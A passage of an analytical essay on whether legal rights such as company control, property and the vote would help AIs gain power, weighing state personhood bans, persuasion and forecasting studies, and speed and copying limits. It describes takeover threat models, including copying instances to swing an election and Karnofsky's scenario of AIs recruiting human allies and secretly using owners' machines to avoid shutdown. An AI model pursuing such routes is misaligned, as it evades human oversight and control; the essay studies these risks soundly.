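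An AI in charge of a US company would gain the use of the company's right to spend on elections, along with its property, contracts and lawyers. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, companies have been able to spend unlimited amounts on independent campaigning, though they still can't give money directly to federal candidates. The majority described companies as associations of citizens, and a company with no members wouldn't fit that description. But the majority also relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech, and that argument would seem to apply whoever is speaking.

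The Delaware General Assembly's draft doesn't mention political spending. It would limit each AIC to a stated purpose, but that purpose could be anything lawful except banking, whether or not for profit. An AI-run campaign group therefore seems possible if the committee admitted one. Legislators who dislike this could write the bill to forbid political spending as a condition of entering the trial. An owner who can overrule the AI is a more general safeguard, and the zero-member company is worrying mainly because it has no such owner.

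### The vote

Unlike humans, AIs can copy themselves before an election. Suppose 160 million people vote, roughly the turnout in a US presidential election, and one side leads by 1.6 million votes. Now suppose the law also lets AIs vote, and a company registers one model that it is running as 10 million separate copies, or instances, all of which favour the losing side.

| What the law counts | Votes the AI adds | Share of all votes | Result |
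|---|---|---|---|
| Stored models | 1 | Almost nothing | Unchanged |
| Running instances | 10 million | 5.9% | The losing side wins by 8.4 million |
| Registered owners | 1 | Almost nothing | Unchanged |

If each AI instance had a vote, someone could buy the election. Suppose an instance costs $1 an hour to run and has to exist for only an hour on polling day. Overturning the result would then take just over 1.6 million instances and cost about $1.6 million. Outnumbering the whole human electorate would cost about $160 million. The $1 figure is invented, but even at $10 an hour, overturning the result would cost only about $16 million.

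Counting stored models may be no safer, because the count depends on how a model is defined. If changing one of a trillion parameters makes a new model, the company can have as many as it likes. It needn't store them all in full, because a list of 160 million such changes, at about ten bytes each, would fit on a phone.

Counting registered owners is the safest rule, provided the owners are human. If companies count too, someone could form 1.6 million of them. At the $1,000 annual tax in the Delaware General Assembly's draft, that would cost $1.6 billion a year, which a very rich firm could afford. If only humans count, each owner has one vote however many AIs they own. The rule is then safe because the AIs themselves have no vote, but supporters of AI suffrage want them to have one.

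Shulman and Bostrom suggest another rule, under which anyone who copies themselves has to share their voting power with the copies. If an AI with one vote made 10 million copies of itself, it and its copies would share that one vote. They argue that this is fair to AIs because humans would surely amend their constitutions in much the same way if people could duplicate themselves. However, the rule would need a reliable record of who copied whom, and it wouldn't limit the number of new AIs that developers trained from scratch.

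The vote also has wider effects than the other rights. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds became a large majority, democratic principles would entitle them to control public spending and the system of property rights. They could then vote themselves the other four rights and stop humans from taking any of them back. The simplest way to prevent this is not to give AIs the vote, and they could have the other four rights without it.

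### What US state bans cover

The four US states that bar AI personhood word their bans differently. The first ban, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 720* (2022), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The governor signed it on 31 March 2022 and it took effect on 1 July, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2022). The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, which was signed on 12 April 2023 according to BillTrack50 (2023), excludes AI from the state's definition of a person. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, weather or astronomical objects.

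Tennessee joined them in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives some of the sponsors' reasons, including chatbots that had appeared on election ballots and robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. In Idaho, Liebman recounts, legislator Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

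These laws rule out natural personhood for AIs and stop an AI from owning property in its own name. They still allow a state to protect AIs from harm, just as a state can punish cruelty to animals without making animals persons.

These laws also do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company. Idaho's law, as reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), preserves the status of companies that the state already recognised. North Dakota's definition of a person still covers organisations, including LLCs in the version that Counsel Stack reproduces. Utah's ban is the broadest, because the Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood to cover the rights of companies as well as those of individuals. But a Utah court could still recognise a company as a person without recognising the software that manages it.

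The bans might keep an AI from formally holding a post that company law reserves for a "person". The Delaware General Assembly's bill, however, defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to a manager. Elsewhere, a human could hold the title and do whatever the AI recommended.

Critics think the bans go too far. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that they close the question permanently, but this is overstated because a later legislature can repeal a statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022 and calls them premature. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in court, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but by June the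 state was holding back on AI regulation. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quotes a legislator who hopes to bring some of his proposals back.

A bill proposed in Ohio comes closer to naming the rights that matter for domination. The bill would prevent AIs from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would hold owners or developers responsible for any harm, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. It would block Bayern's plan if the company were formed in Ohio, but LoPucki's objection would still apply, because the founder could register the company in another state.

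## Testing whether more intelligence brings more power

The argument's third premise is that an AI could do a great deal with a bank account in its name, because greater intelligence brings greater power even when humans resist. If the AI couldn't do much with the account, the account would be harmless.

Hardly anyone would deny a weak form of the claim that more intelligence brings more power. If two firms have the same money and legal standing, the cleverer one will usually do better. The strong form says that enough intelligence makes up for having no money, allies or legal standing. Some people who warn against AI rights rely on the strong form, but it doesn't support their case much, because an AI that could gain power without any of these wouldn't need rights, and withholding them would protect nobody. If only the weak form is true, legal standing matters a great deal, because intelligence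 then mainly helps those who already have some of these advantages.

### Humans and other apes

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. A modest difference in brains seems to have given humans this control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that human survival might similarly come to depend on what a smarter machine decides. Stuart Russell called this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

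Humans have had roughly their present brains for about 300,000 years, but for most of that time they lived in small bands that were little threat to gorillas. Their knowledge, tools and organisation grew much later. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), illustrates this with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, a present-day American of ordinary intelligence. Alice might need a whole day to fetch water, while Bob can have drinks shipped from other continents. Most of Bob's power came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice's time and his. Grace concludes that an AI that merely matched one human mind, with no society to draw on, would achieve almost nothing.

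Barack and Jaegle (2022) generalize this idea in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, including tools, language and other agents. An agent moved to different surroundings will generally perform differently.

The ape comparison shows that a species that accumulates knowledge can end up with complete control over species that don't. But it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because humans accumulate knowledge too, and they start out owning the chips, the power stations and the courts, whereas gorillas never owned anything that early humans needed. The comparison would be much closer if AIs had already built a civilisation of their own that humans could not use.

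### Losing to a better player

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think nobody can know exactly how an AI would defeat humanity, and that this should not reassure anyone. An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, can't predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. He can still predict that he will lose. Likewise, an Aztec watching the first Spanish ships arrive could not have guessed that the strangers carried guns. As the book's website explains in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as a combination of predicting the world and steering it, and a mind better at both would find ways to win that nobody had thought to block.

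Not knowing how a smarter opponent would win is no defence against it. But an amateur chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger one only because both start with the same pieces. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however well they play. Similarly, an AI that owns nothing and runs on someone else's hardware starts with few resources, and private law rights would give it more.

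Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the real world has far more possible moves than chess, including moves outside the rules, such as stealing money or tricking a guard. That is true, so no one can rule out an AI winning from a poor position. But having more possible moves can also help the weaker side, since one of them may exploit a flaw in the stronger side's play. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in 14 games out of 15. He used a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses.

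### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, looked for cases in which a small force overcame a large one. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his earlier study, he argues against a simple model of military takeover in which whoever wants to take over the world must first have more power than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The Portuguese had no obvious technological lead over India or the Middle East, and their country was much poorer.

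Smallpox, the usual alternative explanation for these conquests, killed a great many people in the Americas, but it does not explain Afonso's success in Asia, where disease gave the Portuguese no such help. Alliances seem to explain more. Cortés's army was about 98% native, made up largely of peoples who hated Aztec rule, and he used it against neighbouring states soon after the capital fell. An AI that could exploit human rivalries in this way would not need to defeat humanity as a whole.

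These cases are good evidence against the simple model, but we can learn little about intelligence from them, since nobody thinks Cortés was more intelligent than the people he conquered. He had steel, horses, ships and a talent for finding allies. The three men are also famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez had similar weapons when he landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of those who marched inland survived. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would have to include expeditions like his.

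Allies have to believe that promises made to them will be kept. An AI that could sign enforceable contracts and pay people from its own account would convince them more easily than one that had to work through a human front. Rights would therefore help an AI recruit allies, which was the most important part of the conquerors' method, although an AI could also recruit them illegally, as criminals do.

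### Power that comes from other people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace the concept of intelligence with two others, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Human power in this sense has grown enormously with no change in the human brain, because people kept acquiring better tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades while people and organisations stay in control.

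In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-20th-century technology. The costs are well known, and a lack of ideas isn't what prevents an upgrade.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He compared their doubts about measuring intelligence to a 2017 joke paper that used the same kind of reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One could puzzle over whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size. Alexander's view is that such puzzles matter in borderline cases, but that a jumbo jet is still larger than a human and Mozart was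 still more intelligent than a tree shrew.

This answers the objection that "more intelligent than humans" means nothing, but not the point about power. A jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot but has no power over her. To get from capability to power, Alexander argues that the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces will adopt AI quickly, because the boldest users set the pace and AI is easy to fit into existing work. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Superintelligent systems could then help to remove the external limits, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is plausible, but in this account humans hand over influence, and they would do so whether or not the law gave AIs any rights.

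Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that AI should be compared with humans who have AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who already had image generators. One of her readers objected that if AI is better than a human, two AIs will beat a human working with an AI. Chess supports this objection. Teams of a human and a computer were once stronger than computers alone, but today the human adds almost nothing. A business owner who accepts every recommendation from her software can keep up with any rival that uses the same software, but she no longer decides much. She can still change her mind or sell the business, though, which she couldn't do if the software owned it.

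Intelligence also predicts power rather poorly among humans. Grace cites rough estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, a useful advantage but far from domination. Elected politicians seem to be somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that physicists don't run the world either. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he is the best problem-solver on Earth. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

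Patel's readers made two good replies. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but this shows only that other traits matter too. Another reader argued that a single AI is already a kind of collective, since it can be copied and can share what it learns, so the contrast between a lone genius and a society may not apply. This reply weakens any comparison between an AI and a lone human genius, though how much copying adds is a separate question.

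The evidence from IQ is also limited because people with an IQ of 130 compete against others who are nearly as clever, live equally long and have the same number of hours in the day. Grace anticipates this objection and notes that, in chess at least, the gap between mediocre and excellent humans is large. Even so, income differences between people show only that money and position usually matter more than talent within the human range, not how well a mind far outside that range would do.

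### Whether AIs would share in what humans have built

If human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, AIs might have access to both. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Grace guesses that AIs will be better than people at extracting information from it and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge is harder to learn because nobody has written it down. People learn customs by copying their neighbours, and a factory contains the results of engineering work that even its owner may not understand. She thinks AIs could pick up much of this too, provided people let them work in the same places.

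Knowledge alone does not give an AI access to institutions. An AI could read everything published about banking and still be unable to open an account. Grace points out that people differ greatly in power depending on whether they have a job, an income, an audience, citizenship or high office. All of these are granted by other people, who may refuse to grant them to AIs. Grace sees less reason to expect AIs to build up power step by step if they receive no wages and the proceeds of their work go to human owners.

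Grace wrote her essay to cast doubt on arguments for AI catastrophe, but it also gives legislators a reason to be cautious about AI rights. If power comes from one's place in society, private law rights would give AIs a source of power that intelligence alone doesn't provide. Someone convinced by Grace should therefore be more careful about letting AIs own property, while being less afraid of clever AIs in general.

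Grace expects moderately superhuman AIs with such rights to do as most people do, selling their labour and buying what they need rather than trying to build a private stock of technology to rival everyone else's. An AI twice as clever as any human would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. A single AI somewhat better than von Neumann would be a very well-paid employee. It would not threaten a sudden takeover, though this picture fits the gradual version of the argument fairly well.

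In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that the objections disappear if the case for catastrophe is stated slightly differently. For example, the case could be about a very large number of AIs that together do more thinking than humanity. Grace accepts that this would be a different situation. She thinks AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over, but AIs that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not. The risk of a takeover then depends on how much AI there is and whose goals it is working towards.

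### Long plans in a chaotic world

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps least with the long-term planning a takeover requires. Because the world is chaotic, small unknown details grow into large differences, so extra calculation helps less the further ahead anyone plans. They also expected humans to have AI tools for short-term tasks, which would cancel much of the advantage of an AI pursuing long-term goals.

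The limit can be severe. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate offsets about ten doublings, so the forecast stays good for only about twenty days longer. Another twenty days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

But an agent doesn't always need to see far ahead. A sailor can cross an ocean without predicting the waves, because she corrects her course as she goes. Small advantages can also add up if an agent can use them often. Someone who bets 10% of her money at even odds, and wins 55% of the time, will typically multiply it about 150-fold over a thousand bets, if she can find people to take the other side. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore applies well to a mastermind whose plan depends on foreseeing events years away, but less well to a patient trader or a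 business that makes slightly better decisions every day. Their point about AI tools also depends on people being able to trust the tools.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions. They expected AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought humans were already forecasting almost as accurately as unforeseeable events allow.

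In the latest direct comparison, from the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had lost by about 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI. A larger team of all 274 AIs did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

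Other results are slightly more favourable to AI. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. That comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, statistically adjusted to bring them up to date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans "left the track two years ago". Dominus (2026), in *the copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, reliably beat the market price they were given with the question.

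So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held, but only narrowly. It may not matter much whether it continues to hold. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting is a bad test of what AI can do, because most events that people care about are as hard to predict as next month's weather. Its author once compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were only very slightly better. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting.

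An AI that wanted power would need to forecast the effects of its own actions, such as what would happen if it bought a particular company or backed a particular senator. These are conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters and expected gradual improvement.

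People are already making money from AI forecasts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio, the Hindustan Times reports, and a developer at a rival company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is one of the best in the history of Kalshi, the market where he bet, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI trader would earn. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* adds that another forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. In each case AI made the forecasts and humans received the money or the advice, but an AI with private law rights and no owner could have kept the $1.94 million.

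### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into anything would hardly need rights, because it could persuade legislators to grant them or an owner to do as it wished. Grace imagines one future in which AIs own nothing and cannot vote, but speak so movingly about being a suffering minority that people might still hand them power.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion up to that time. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. When the researchers combined everything that made the models more persuasive, the conversations moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later,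 over a third of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained.

The source of the models' persuasiveness is more relevant to the premise than the size of the effect. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Making models larger, or giving them personal information about the listener, had less effect. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive models made more false claims. If a model's size is a rough guide to its general ability, then specialised skill contributed more to persuasion than intelligence did.

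People are also harder to persuade when they already care about the subject. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by less than 2. The larger shift is still several times the usual effect of a television advertisement.

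None of this quite tests Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi et al., 2025) came closer. Volunteers took an online quiz and earned money for correct answers, while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well out of date, tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. Volunteers chose the answer Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. Volunteers earned less when Claude argued for wrong answers.

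That is an advantage over motivated amateurs in a quiz with small prizes. The volunteers had no friend or lawyer to ask, and nobody was arguing the other side. An AI that lobbied a parliament for more rights would face opponents, some of whom would also use AI. The experiments make it plausible that AIs could help win support for their own rights, especially while most voters have not thought about the issue, but they aren't evidence that an AI could talk an unwilling owner into handing over a company.

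### Paid work

If power comes mainly from taking part in the economy, the ability to do paid work may be the most informative measure. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a lot since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do today.

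The index is directly relevant to the gradual version of the argument because it measures what the software business from the earlier example would have to do to earn its fees. If the business did acceptable work on only half its projects, it would disappoint many clients, unless it could tell good work from bad and turn down the jobs it could not do. It might manage that, since AI is cheap enough that the business could attempt each job several times and send only the best result.

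The index does not measure most of what turns work into power. Each project comes with a description and a client, so the agent does not have to find customers, agree a price or chase an unpaid invoice. Freelancers are also not a powerful group, even though many are highly skilled. They do what the client asks and hand over the result. A rising score means that AIs can produce more value, but who keeps that value depends on the law.

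### Consistency

An AI that ran its own affairs would have to be reliable as well as intelligent, since one foolish payment could ruin it. Solving difficult problems doesn't show that an AI is reliable, even though AIs have now found mathematical results that humans had failed to reach for generations.

Small error rates matter in long plans. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step plan a little over half the time and a 100-step plan about 5% of the time. Real agents do better because they can check their work and try again.

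However, an opponent would look for the mistakes they miss. KataGo's weakness did not matter in ordinary games, but KataGo lost 14 times to someone who knew how to find it. Governments or rival firms in a contest with an AI would have good reason to search for simple situations that it handles badly, and they would have AI to help them. The AI could also use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses, so its present lapses are a poor guide to how long people could defend themselves this way.

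## Testing how much speed and copying add

An AI no smarter than its human rivals might still overtake them by working faster or in greater numbers. The argument's fourth premise is that AIs can do both. That premise conflates thinking faster, working without rest and running many copies, which help with different kinds of work.

Suppose a client orders a program that would take a human developer two weeks. If the software business from the earlier example thinks ten times faster than the developer but keeps office hours, it delivers the program in one working day. If it thinks at human speed but never stops, it works 168 hours a week instead of 40 and delivers in a little over three days. If it runs ten copies that think at human speed and keep office hours, it can serve ten clients at once, but each client still waits two weeks unless the copies can divide a job among themselves. A human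 firm can also grow by hiring, but it has to find and train its staff, while a new copy starts out knowing whatever the original knew.

Speed and copies both cost money. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a mode in which Anthropic's models produce text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Every extra copy needs its own computing power. An AI with private law rights could buy more speed and copies for itself. Without those rights, it would have only what its owner will pay for, or what it can get by stealing or recruiting human helpers.

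### Outnumbering humans

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He supposes, without arguing for it, that people somehow keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and then considers whether the AIs would succeed.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and his estimate relies on that difference. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the two gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about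 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies thought at human speed and never rested, they would do the work of about 1.3 billion employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them.

Karnofsky expected the number of copies to grow from there. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions. To avoid being switched off, they would need property that humans did not control. He suggested they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or secretly use their owners' machines while appearing to work normally.

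In the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of computer clusters projected for about 2027. One million copies running without rest would do the work of between 44 million and 440 million full-time employees. The top of that range is not far below Karnofsky's figure, which was based on a theoretical model, and three million copies at the top speed would match it. Amodei was describing a system he expected rather than one that existed, so the range is only a rough guide.

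It is less clear how much power these numbers would give AIs. India has more than a billion people but does not dominate the world. Karnofsky could answer that copies of one model might all pursue the same goal, unlike the people of India. His argument therefore depends more on coordination than on headcount. He also assumes that AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would all be willing to cooperate against humans, so he discounts the idea that they would keep one another in check. If they were not willing, humans would have hundreds of millions of AIs on their side.

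Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require AI rights. He notes that a headquarters officially owned by human allies would be hard for the authorities to detect. A right to own property would let AIs acquire land and servers lawfully, but their preparations would be harder to hide because their names would appear on public registers. Karnofsky accepts that AIs may deserve rights and would like a compromise that respects them, but he doesn't expect AIs to offer one if they can win outright.

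### Waiting for the slow steps

Amodei adds that a fast AI may have to wait for the physical world, or for other software, to respond. These waits can greatly limit how much time the AI saves. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 20 of them are work that has to happen at human speed. If an AI does the other 80 days' work 1,000 times faster, that part takes just under two hours. The whole project still takes slightly more than 20 days, so it runs only about five times faster. Making the AI a million times faster would save less than two hours more.

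If a share *s* of the work has to run at human speed and an AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole project runs 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. This is called Amdahl's law. If *k* is 1,000, the project runs about 91 times faster when 1% of the work has to run at human speed, but only about twice as fast when half of it does.

Slow steps take up a large share of the time in many of the things an AI would have to do to gain power. The durations below are invented but not unusual.

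| Project | Thinking and paperwork | Waiting and physical work | Total with thinking 1,000 times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a factory | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 1.5 times faster |
| Developing a drug | 36 months | 84 months | 84 months | 1.4 times faster |
| Winning a lawsuit | 6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 1.3 times faster |

A fast AI would still have to wait for physical processes and other people. Concrete takes time to set, and machine suppliers have other customers. AI can propose candidate drugs in bulk, but people still have to test them in clinical trials, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental testing in general as slow and expensive. An AI might draft a perfect legal complaint in a few seconds and still wait a year and a half, as other litigants do, because the other side gets time to respond and the judge has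 other cases. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would add to these delays.

Copying gets around part of this. An AI-run company could test 10,000 molecules at once if it had the laboratory space, or sue 10,000 people at once. No single test or lawsuit would finish sooner, but most defendants can't afford to fight for 18 months, and many would settle. The right to sue may therefore be worth more to an AI than the table indicates. The number of judges would then be the limit, and if AIs filed enough lawsuits, the courts would slow down for everybody, including the AIs.

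### How fast AI teams have worked

Some of the most impressive speeds come from mathematics, which has very few slow steps. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents started to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. People had expected this to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* mentions a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same work.

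Five years is about 170 times as long as 11 days, but that comparison overstates the AI's speed advantage. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, and that most of their code does not yet meet the main public library's standards. The agents also worked through the night, so their 11 days equalled about six and a half human working weeks. They seem to have underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed "1–3 weeks" in their shared plan for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening.

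In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, which took 28.7 hours. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that this team used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so copying can't explain all of the ninefold gain. The run also shows how one hard part can hold up a large team. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that the lead agent eventually assigned about 750 helpers to a single theorem, which they broke into 2,418 smaller tasks. They proved it at hour 28.4, and the team completed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

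The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint that the company gave them. When the system found a serious gap in one published argument, two human specialists helped to close it, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

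Biology has more slow steps. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would have taken an expert weeks or even months. If an expert would have needed three months, the agents finished about 100 times sooner. But the search was inefficient, because the agents ran for nearly 20,000 hours in total, about 40 times the roughly 500 hours an expert works in three months.

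One agent noticed a pattern resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. After that, the pace dropped. When the discovery was announced, nobody knew what the new system did, and human scientists were doing all the experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) adds that the company had to build its own laboratory for this kind of work.

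In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, many scientists reported that their backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science. These are scientists' own impressions, so they are weak evidence of how fast an all-AI laboratory would be. But growing backlogs are what we would expect from Amdahl's law if scientists can produce hypotheses faster but can't test them any faster.

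### When more copies stop helping

Large teams of AIs have some of the same problems as large teams of people. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes 50 agents whose colony in the video game never thrived. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to look after one piece of bone meal. Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of agents did worse than their best member, even when told who that was, because they compromised between the expert and everyone else. They also found that bigger teams did worse still (UA.News' *Anthropic study flags ethical risks of AI agent teams*).

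An Anthropic study from August 2026 measured the effect of coordination among AI agents. In one experiment, 45 agents searched software for security flaws while sharing a forum. According to a Chinese-language account by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, the team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it had searched much more code and produced about four times as much text. Within the same parts of the code, finding each flaw took about the same resources either way. When tasks depended on one another, adding agents did not automatically speed up the work.

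Unlike the Minecraft colonists, the mathematical teams had a program that checked each piece of proof and accepted or rejected it, so the agents could build on one another's work without having to trust it or argue about it. Copying seems to add most when a job divides into pieces that are easy to check. Much software work divides this way, and more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. The work of running a bank or a political campaign is harder to divide and check.

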